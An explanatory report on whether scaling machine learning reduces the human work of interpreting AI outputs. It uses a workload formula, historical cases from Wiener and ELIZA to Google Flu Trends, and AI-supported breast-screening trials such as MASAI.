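# Does scaling machine learning reduce the need for human interpretation of AI outputs?

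## What interpreting an output involves and how to count it

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer writes. Developers start with a mathematical function that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the function performs well on the examples. The result is a trained model. An output is whatever the model returns for an input, such as a probability of rain, a label on an X-ray, a paragraph of text or a working program.

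Scaling means giving a model more parameters, more training data or more computing power ("compute"), including the compute it uses while producing an answer. Scaling tends to improve outputs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a test at OpenAI from real work tasks in 44 occupations. They ran two models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and performance rose with effort. People disagree about whether better outputs need less human attention, partly because they count different things.

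### Meaning, correctness and consequence

Suppose a company gives a model a forty-page supply contract and gets back a one-page summary that includes the line "Either party may end the agreement on 60 days' notice." Someone has to work out what the line means. It could report a single clause or be an inference from several, and it may or may not cover orders the company has already placed. Someone also has to check the line against the contract, since the period might be 90 days or a schedule at the back might make an exception. Even if the line is right, someone still has to decide what to do about it. A manager who depends on this supplier, for example, may want to renegotiate.

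Interpreting an output means working out what it means, whether it is correct and what follows from it. Naito (2026) divides a reviewer's work in nearly the same way in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on patent offices, courts and journals that receive growing numbers of AI-assisted submissions. In "triage", the reviewer decides what type of statement a passage makes, because a fact has to be true while an inference only has to be plausible. In "judgment", the reviewer applies the standard for that type, and "response" is the action that follows. Generated text needs triage because it can contain different types of statement, whereas a thermometer reading is always a temperature.

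Explaining a model, which means finding out how it arrived at an output, is a separate task. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. In the contract example, an explanation would trace which clauses and internal calculations led to "60 days". A lawyer can check the notice period without this explanation, and an engineer who had it might still not know whether the company should change supplier.

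NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework the agency is now revising, makes the same distinction. It uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means given the system's purpose. Computer scientists, however, often use the two words interchangeably, and many use "interpretability" for research into a model's internals, which is explanation in Broniatowski's sense.

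There is some evidence that users experience interpretation and explanation separately. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, asked people to try systems that build machine learning models automatically and then fill in a long survey. Among the 43 who finished, answers about making sense of the output clustered apart from answers about how the system had produced it, and the correlation between the clusters was a modest 0.33. It was a small convenience sample, and one question, about the reasoning behind a prediction, belonged to both clusters. An explanation may well help someone interpret an output, but producing the explanation is a separate task.

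### The two positions

The argument that scaling reduces the need for interpretation starts from the fact that interpretation takes work. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, pointed out that interpretation "may not always be necessary in machine learning", with chess playing and face recognition as examples. They added that it may be costly and error-prone because humans do it. On this view, people interpret outputs mainly to make up for a model's shortcomings. They check for errors and work out what the model meant when its output is unclear or doesn't match what they wanted.

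A larger model that errs less and infers more of what its user intends removes those reasons for one kind of work after another. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) simulates people working with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. When the share of a person's intent that the agent can infer rises from none to 99%, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 units to 0.06. For routine work that a machine can check, such as simple bug fixes with automated tests, Liang expects human effort to shrink to a small fixed amount, however large the task. Models may also take over some of the checking. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges promising results from methods such as having several models debate an answer, though it rejects the idea that this makes people unnecessary. The strongest version of the position requires only that error rates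 be low enough, across enough kinds of work, that checking is no longer worth the effort.

People who expect scaling to increase interpretation can accept nearly all of that. They argue that users turn to a better model more often, for longer and more intricate outputs, and for work that has no ground truth, meaning no agreed correct answer to check the outputs against. *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that argues for bringing the humanities into AI design, describes AI as already entering such areas, where conventional benchmarks fail and the work requires interpretive judgement.

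Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the argument in economic terms. They model a cost of automating a task, which falls as compute and accumulated knowledge grow, and a cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and so falls much less. As the gap widens, the human capacity to verify becomes the limit on growth. They observe that the first widely adopted AI products produced output a person can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short bursts of code, and that agents are now taking on longer tasks with higher stakes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) applies a similar argument to research. A more capable system lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, without making each paper correspondingly easier to check. Even very reliable systems wouldn't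 solve this problem, because people could still submit work from less reliable ones.

Another argument doesn't depend on quantity. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that a system that verified its own outputs perfectly would ensure correctness but not accountability, because in high-stakes fields someone has to understand the content and accept responsibility for using it.

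Much of this is theory. Liang's numbers come from a simulation, and Catalini and colleagues reason from assumed cost curves. The two sides are also partly discussing different quantities, since one focuses mostly on the attention each output needs and the other on the total across all outputs.

### The workload formula

Interpretive workload is the human time needed to interpret a system's outputs over some period. It is a product of three numbers:

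**workload = number of outputs × share needing a person × minutes each**

Naito uses a shorter version, which multiplies the number of submissions that require review by the time each one takes. Measuring the share of outputs that require review separately is useful because a better model can increase the number of outputs while reducing that share.

Suppose a firm gets 1,000 outputs a month from a model, and people have to look at 40% of them for 10 minutes each. That takes about 67 hours. The firm then buys a better model. Only 10% of outputs now need a person, but staff like the model and use it for 8,000 outputs a month, so the workload rises to about 133 hours. Suppose the model also handles the easy cases alone and passes the rest to people, a rule that researchers call deferral. People now get the hard cases, which take 25 minutes each, and the workload rises to about 333 hours.

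| Illustrative case | Outputs | Share needing a person | Minutes each | Total hours | Average minutes per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 40% | 10 | 67 | 4 |
| Better model, more use | 8,000 | 10% | 10 | 133 | 1 |
| Better model, more use, harder cases | 8,000 | 10% | 25 | 333 | 2.5 |

The workload falls only if the new product is smaller than the old one. Write N for the number of outputs, s for the share and m for the minutes, with 1 for before and 2 for after. The condition is N₂s₂m₂ < N₁s₁m₁, and dividing both sides by N₁s₂m₂ gives

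**N₂ / N₁ < (s₁ / s₂) × (m₁ / m₂)**

Total hours of interpretation fall only if use grows by less than the factor by which the average interpretation time per output shrinks. Cutting the share of outputs that need a person from 40% to 10% is a factor of 4 if each of those outputs still takes 10 minutes, so the firm's hours stay the same at 4,000 outputs. If each takes 25 minutes, the factor drops to 1.6 and hours stay the same at 1,600 outputs. To get 8,000 outputs with no extra hours at 25 minutes per interpretation, the firm would need a model that passes only 2% of them to a person.

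But by the same arithmetic, if the number of outputs stays at 1,000, the better model cuts the workload to 17 hours, or to 42 if the remaining cases are hard. The result therefore depends heavily on whether something outside the model limits how much people use it. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls the caseload. A patent office does not control how many applications it receives. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

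If volume keeps growing, a single improvement only postpones overload. Naito calculates that if workload grows by 30% a year and review capacity is otherwise flat, doubling that capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in workload delays it by 11.4 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and overload arrives only if growth continues. The result gives some support to both sides, because 11 years is a long delay.

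### Need per output, total need and kind of need

In the invented example, the average need per output falls from 4 minutes to 2.5 while the total rises fivefold. A claim that scaling "reduces the need" could therefore be true of the average and false of the total. Similarly, in Liang's model, a more capable agent that also corrects itself reduces human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the amount of work. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality comes from the model's assumptions, chiefly that a constant share of decisions is new to the agent. It might not hold for an agent that learned during a task.

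The kind of interpretation needed can also change, which a total in hours doesn't show. Naito argues that accuracy mainly reduces the work of judging whether outputs are right. It doesn't reduce the work of responding, because people have more to act on when they accept more outputs, or the work of triage, because a general-purpose model can return any type of statement. If a model never misread a contract, lawyers wouldn't have to check its readings, but managers would have more clauses to act on. Naito has no measurements for this. A better model could plausibly also label its inferences as inferences and draft the response, which would reduce the triage and response work that Naito expects to remain.

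In one of the few studies to measure review time in minutes, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster than the experts. Including the experts' review time, and the time they spend doing the work themselves on the 61% of tasks where the model's version didn't win, reduces the speedup to 1.12 times with one model attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts. The win rate is from 2025, and newer models should do better. But Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even a flawless model would make the work only 3.6 times faster if someone spent 109 minutes reviewing every output. A larger speedup would require shorter reviews or fewer outputs that need review. Shorter reviews are quite possible, because the 109 minutes come from graders seeing a task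 for the first time, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect review time to fall as professionals get used to the task.

In software, people often count more than interpretation. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) defines an "oversight burden" that includes reviewing, repairing and integrating AI-generated work. This burden grows with the complexity of the work, and some practitioners report that it exceeds the effort the AI saved. Repair isn't interpretation, so these reports probably overstate the interpretive workload.

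### Need and practice

The formula counts the time people need to spend, which can differ from the time they do spend. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get a model's draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes, leaving two wrong figures in the brief. Measuring only the time spent would make the careless analyst look more efficient, although both drafts needed the same checking.

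We also have to decide what counts as needing a check. Almost any output could be wrong, so if that possibility were enough, the share needing a check would always be 100%. Lijo instead compares the time checking takes with the time it saves. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, while the damage from a missed one takes 600 to deal with. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. The chance of catching one in the first minute of checking is roughly a fifth of the error rate, so checking is worth starting only if the error rate exceeds 5/590, or about 0.85%. Below that threshold, which falls as the stakes rise, it is sensible not to check and the need has gone.

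This calculation sets a precise target for anyone who expects interpretation to shrink, but only for correctness, because it leaves out meaning and consequence. Showing with 95% confidence that a model has reached the target requires checking 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

People who overrate a model stop checking its outputs too early, and they can hardly judge it accurately unless it performs consistently and predictably. In Lijo's calculation, someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once missed errors are counted (this holds for error rates above about 8.5%). Lijo also had an AI reviewer check AI drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs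 instead of none. The experiment used a single AI model as the reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

The same can happen across a whole organisation. Naito points out that when the workload exceeds the hours available, reviewers either skip some outputs or read each one less thoroughly. A firm with 100 hours for the 333-hour workload above can review only 30% of it properly, and its timesheets will show 100 hours, not the 333 needed. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to review too little, because a firm that deploys unverified systems keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that reports of large volumes of code passing through human approval don't show how deeply anyone reviewed the code or whether the approval step changed any verdict.

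A fall in recorded review time could therefore mean either that there is less need for human interpretation or that people have stopped checking. To tell which, Lijo proposes an independent audit of the finished work. Auditors would count the errors that remained in work done with and without AI help, without knowing which work was which.

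## Reading computer results before deep learning, 1960 to 2011

Both positions are decades older than today's models. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that machines could act faster than people could understand them. Four months later Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied in the same journal that a machine does only what people have told it to do.

### Wiener and Samuel

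The main example in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was IBM's checkers program, which Samuel had written. A program of this kind scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. It periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this training the machine could beat its programmer. He argued that designers and operators lose track of many of the steps by which such a machine reaches its conclusions.

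Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried mainly that it would finish its task before they did, when their criticism could no longer change anything. People who can't interrupt a machine therefore have to make sure in advance that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

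Samuel's main reply, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine is "not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he said, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. Samuel (1981) held to this view in comments on an older Wiener paper, calling Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complaining that people who shared them blamed the computer for human failings. Wiener partly agreed that people were at fault, describing the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*.

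Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but people may still not understand that behaviour in time. The bottle factory follows its owner's instructions exactly, and the owner can still understand the result too late. People can also misread a program's result even when the program doesn't surprise its author. In 1962 Samuel's program won a single publicised game against a player named Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people exaggerated this win over the years until many believed that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

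Wiener's timing argument is also limited to machines that act on their outputs before anyone reads them. It doesn't apply to a program that prints a chess move, because a person has time to read the move before it is played.

The US stock market provided a test on 6 May 2010, fifty years to the day after Wiener's article. An investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. It finished in about 20 minutes, although the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. The Dow Jones index was briefly down almost 1,000 points on the day. Staff at the two federal market regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, which gave the sale a leading role in the fall, though the exchange disputed how large a role. Both of Wiener's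 conditions held, since the program was too fast for people to follow and its instructions poorly matched the firm's real purpose. But an automatic rule stopped the slide by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange's staff had decided in advance which conditions would trigger a pause, so nobody had to interpret anything at the time.

### ELIZA and what users read into it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, showed how much meaning people could find in output that contained very little. His program ELIZA held typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained that it looked for keywords in the user's sentence, chose the highest-ranked one and applied a template attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could split the sentence around "you" and "me", drop the beginning and put a stock phrase before the rest to produce "What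 makes you think I hate you". It did not need to represent what hating someone means to do this. If it found no keyword, it made a remark with no content or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Patients credit the therapist with knowledge and insight, and ELIZA's users did the same with the program. Weizenbaum called these assumptions "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

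Historians disagree about why Weizenbaum built ELIZA. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret each other and machines, and never meant to invent the chatbot. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes ELIZA as a test of whether people would attribute intelligence to the simplest possible program. Weizenbaum had been interested in such illusions before. Shrager points out that in a 1962 article about a program for the board game gomoku, Weizenbaum cared less about the simple algorithm than about its "wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

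IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users wanted to be alone with ELIZA. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some professionals thought such programs could save labour. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who had a similar program, suggested in 1966 that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

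Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by observing that a program loses its magic once someone explains it. The secretary's behaviour suggests that an explanation may not change how people interpret the output. But these are anecdotes, and nobody measured how many users ELIZA fooled. ELIZA is also an awkward example to use against scaling because it was tiny, and a larger model can supply much more of the meaning and leave less for the user to invent. ELIZA does show that fluency isn't evidence that a text needs no checking.

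How much checking a conversation needs depends partly on its purpose. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that neither people nor machines understand anything absolutely, and that a conversation's purpose determines how much understanding is enough. A misunderstanding that is tolerable in small talk would be serious in a medical consultation.

### Programs nobody understands

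By 1976 Weizenbaum was more worried about large programs than small ones. Teams wrote them over many years, other people patched them, and the original programmers left, until nobody knew all the rules in the program. He concluded that nobody could state the criteria behind the decisions people made with the program's help, and that nobody dared to change those criteria because a change in one place might break something in another. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning and wrote that it had already come true.

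One of his examples was the secret US bombing of Cambodia. He wrote that the Pentagon had its computers turn true reports of air strikes into false ones, and that senior officials believed the false reports because they came from a computer. Researchers later called this kind of trust "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement.

The example doesn't fit his argument very well, because whoever rigged the program understood it. The officials needed a second source to compare with the printout, and they could have used one without knowing anything about the software. Much ordinary software can be checked the same way. Few bank employees could explain how the bank's systems work, but a customer can check a statement against receipts. A program that nobody can explain becomes a problem for interpretation only when its outputs are also hard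 to check.

### A proof too long to read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Their proof of this four-colour theorem took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

Their proof starts by supposing that the theorem is false, which means there must be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed, largely by hand, that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used the computer to show that it couldn't contain any. If a map contains one of these arrangements, a four-colouring of some smaller map can always be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. Every map smaller than the smallest counterexample has a four-colouring by assumption,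 so the counterexample can't exist. But there were too many cases for anyone to check the computer's part by hand.

In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether mathematicians knew the four-color theorem to be true. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check that every step follows. For this theorem, mathematicians had to trust a computer run, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who check the early proofs of a genius named Simon and find them all correct. Later, Simon's proofs become too long for anyone else to follow, and the others start to write "Simon says" where a justification should go. Tymoczko asked why "the computer says" should count as a proof if "Simon says" does not. The computer may have only carried out the steps of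 an ordinary formal proof, but our evidence that this proof exists already assumes that the computer is reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. Surveying the steps is a method of checking, he argued, and mathematicians can adopt a better method without changing what counts as a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and so on whoever or whatever did them. Experience gave the critics some support, because the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand turned out to be less secure than Tymoczko's contrast suggests. In the early 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, went through about 40% of that part and found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired.

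In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished rewriting that proof for Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. Coq verified the traditional reasoning and the correctness of the programs for the 633 cases. This removed any reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they express the theorem, and to trust Coq's small core and the hardware.

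The Coq proof of the four colour theorem is a strong example for people who expect the need for interpretation to shrink. People had to check only a short statement instead of thousands of pages, and mathematicians now use the same method on proofs by AI systems. However, the saving depended on a separate checking program and a field with exact rules, and it covered only correctness. Mathematicians learned little from the Coq result about why four colours are enough. Tymoczko's question also still applies in a weaker form, because people who accept the theorem rely on a machine, though they have good reasons to trust it.

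### What automation leaves to people

Few workplaces have anything like Coq. In most, a person watches the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined this arrangement in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", drawing mainly on industrial process control and flying.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant partly because they regard its human operators as unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators therefore keep the most difficult work and must also watch a system that rarely fails. People are bad at this kind of watching, and she cited research showing that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

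When the system fails, the operators have to take over, but they may have lost the ability to do so. Manual skill fades without practice. So does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people remember what they use often and learn from seeing the results of their own decisions. The operators of Bainbridge's time had learned by running plants by hand. She warned that automated plants relied on those skills and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have them. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually controlled plants, they often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but they don't have that much time in an emergency.

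Operators also can't fully check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it decides faster and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and there is little reason to trust that judgement if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need operators to step in least often, may need the most investment in operator training. She recommended realistic simulators and regular periods of manual control.

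In terms of the workload formula, her argument is that automation lowers the share of cases that need a person but raises the minutes each one takes. Automation also adds work that the formula leaves out, since operators have to spend hours practising to be able to interpret the rare hard case at all.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's findings and ran no experiment. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of her argument in 2014 by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switching off some of the automation. Even pilots who rarely practised could still handle the controls and scan the instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. These results support her argument about diagnosis more than her argument about manual skill.

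The overall record of flying gives less support to Bainbridge's argument. Airliners went from three crew members in the cockpit to two as automation took over the flight engineer's work, and fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades. Lifts are an even clearer counterexample. They once had human operators, but today a faulty lift stops until a mechanic can fix it, so nobody has to stay in practice at driving it. Her argument is strongest for systems like aircraft, which can't simply stop when the automation fails.

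### Prediction without theory

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described a similar dispute in his own field. One group, which he estimated included 98% of statisticians, assumes a model of the process that produced the data, fits it to the data and draws conclusions from the fitted parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases well.

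Breiman argued for the second culture. In one of his examples, statisticians had used logistic regression, a standard method of the first culture, to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients would survive. Its predictions were wrong 17.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, but he thought it was a mistake to draw conclusions from a readable model that predicts badly.

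Breiman used "interpretability" to mean being able to see how the model works, which this report calls explanation. He still wanted to learn from the results, and used the forest to find which measurements mattered most for survival. A doctor with a better forecast would still have to choose a treatment. In a comment published with the article, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those that produced the data. He argued that such predictions become much less certain without some understanding of the process.

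Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, took Breiman's position to its limit by asking whether science needs anything beyond "naked prediction", numbers without any account of the things behind them. They suggested that if Newton had applied machine learning to astronomical data, he might have had hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that predicted orbits and never found the inverse-square law. They found none of the usual defences of theory decisive, including simplicity and efficiency, and defended it mainly on the grounds that people value understanding for its own sake. Even naked prediction, they noted, requires a person to choose the prediction task, the algorithm, the inputs and the data.

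Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued in "The End of Theory" (2008) that with enough data, scientists can rely on correlation and stop building models and testing hypotheses. His evidence came largely from Google, which ranked web pages and translated languages without any theory of what the pages meant or how the languages worked.

Hansen and Quinon (2023), in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning*, answered him with two of machine learning's best-known scientific successes. One was a 2017 system that classified photographs of skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. Dermatologists had labelled its 129,450 training images, and the developers used a medical taxonomy to group 2,032 types of lesion into 757 classes with enough examples in each. The other was AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Its developers trained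 it on structures that biologists had collected over 50 years and built knowledge of physics and biology into its design. In both cases experts defined the problem, created and prepared the data, and decided how to test the result and which errors mattered. In a first screening for skin cancer, for example, a false alarm is usually better than a missed tumour.

This is a convincing answer to Anderson's claim that researchers need no prior knowledge. It has less bearing on how much interpretation the outputs need, because Hansen and Quinon deliberately leave out what happens once people use the finished model. Most of the work they describe happens once, and by 2022 AlphaFold's developers had released more than 200 million predicted structures, so very little expert labour went into each one. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not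 Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* (2026). They accept that machines displace scientists by degrees, but hold that creating, testing and interpreting a model's outputs can't be outsourced to machine learning. They support this largely by describing how scientists work with these models now, which can't show that the division of labour is permanent.

### Google Flu Trends

Five months after Anderson's article, Google launched Flu Trends, a service that put his idea into practice. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its developers had compared 50 million common search terms with past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and kept the 45 that together matched best. On data held back for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's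 figures. The estimates were available after about a day, compared with one to two weeks for the CDC's.

The service then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring, outside the usual season. Google revised the model, which then began to overestimate flu. In early 2013 *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was estimating more than twice the CDC's figure. David Lazer and colleagues found in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends.

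Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, the developers had fitted 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were seasonal. The developers had removed searches about high-school basketball by hand, since basketball and flu have the same season. Second, Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, and this changed what people typed. Cox had described this problem of predicting for conditions unlike those that produced the data.

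Search data could still be useful without people interpreting each weekly estimate. When Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends with the delayed CDC figures, the average error fell to 0.232, lower than with either source alone. In 2015, the year Google stopped publishing its estimates, Shihao Yang and colleagues presented a model that retrained itself every week on the latest CDC data and outperformed Flu Trends. Nobody had to give the model a theory of flu, but it did need the CDC's figures as ground truth, and those came from clinics where staff had seen the patients.

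## Medical diagnosis: how much reading machines took over, 2016 to 2026

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. They work out what a shadow on a scan is, whether it is a real abnormality and what the patient needs next. Researchers have been trying to automate part of this work with machine learning for about a decade, so radiology is the longest test of whether better systems leave people with less to interpret.

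### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage objected. Neural networks had just become good at classifying images, which seemed to be most of what radiologists did.

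Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. Their average US salary was $571,000 in 2025. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expected the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years, or less than 1% a year. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. This is weaker evidence about interpretation, because technologists take the images and radiologists read them.

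Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

Gans separates Hinton's forecast about what AI could do from his advice to stop training people. For the advice to be right, hospitals would also have had to adopt the systems, regulators to allow them, and the number of scans to stay within what the remaining radiologists could handle. The advice was also risky because a US radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals couldn't have quickly replaced the missing trainees if the forecast had been wrong.

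In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, published in August 2026, Spanish radiologists gave several reasons why AI had not replaced them. José Luis del Cura, a former president of their professional society, said that AI has improved image quality, which leads doctors to order more scans, and that diagnostic tools have often increased demand for radiologists' reports. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, said AI creates more work than it removes. For example, it often marks a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour, which someone then has to rule out. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the society's AI committee, argued that radiologists have always weighed symptoms, history and the consequences of treatment as well as recognising patterns.

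These radiologists are talking about their own profession, and none of them gave figures for the extra work. But scan numbers have grown, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists reported that demand for CT and MRI scans rose by 8% in 2024, while the number of radiologists rose by 4.7%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts more work in breast screening because new guidelines extend it to younger and older women.

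As the workload formula shows, the profession can grow even if each scan needs less interpretation. To measure how AI changes the work itself, researchers have to compare reading the same number of scans with and without AI.

### Deferral by threshold

Breast screening is a good place to measure how much reading machines took over, because the programme decides how many women it invites. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and in many European programmes two radiologists read each one, since the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Screening finds cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women.

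In the simplest form of deferral, software gives each mammogram a risk score and the programme sets a threshold. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scores above the threshold, and only one reads each mammogram below it, where the software in effect replaces the second reader.

Suppose a programme takes 100,000 mammograms. Reading each one twice requires 200,000 readings. If the 90% with the lowest scores go to one reader and the other 10% to two, the programme needs 90,000 + 20,000 = 110,000 readings, a cut of 45%. In general, if a share *p* of the images goes to two readers and the rest to one, the cut is

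**(1 − p) / 2**

This saving can never exceed half, however good the software is, because at least one person still reads every image. Larger savings require a second threshold, below which no one reads the image. If 70% of the images went to no reader, 20% to one and 10% to two, the programme would need 40,000 readings instead of 200,000, a cut of 80%.

The software can be wrong about some women as long as it ranks the images well enough that few cancers fall below the threshold. The rule for using the software matters as much as the software itself. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, researchers added AI to two human readers instead of replacing one. This can catch more cancers, but it gives radiologists extra flagged images to discuss.

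### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of deferral in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the full group.

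The software, Transpara, was trained on more than 200,000 examinations. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they turned on the marks only after looking at the image without them. For the 1% of images with the highest scores, they were instructed to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

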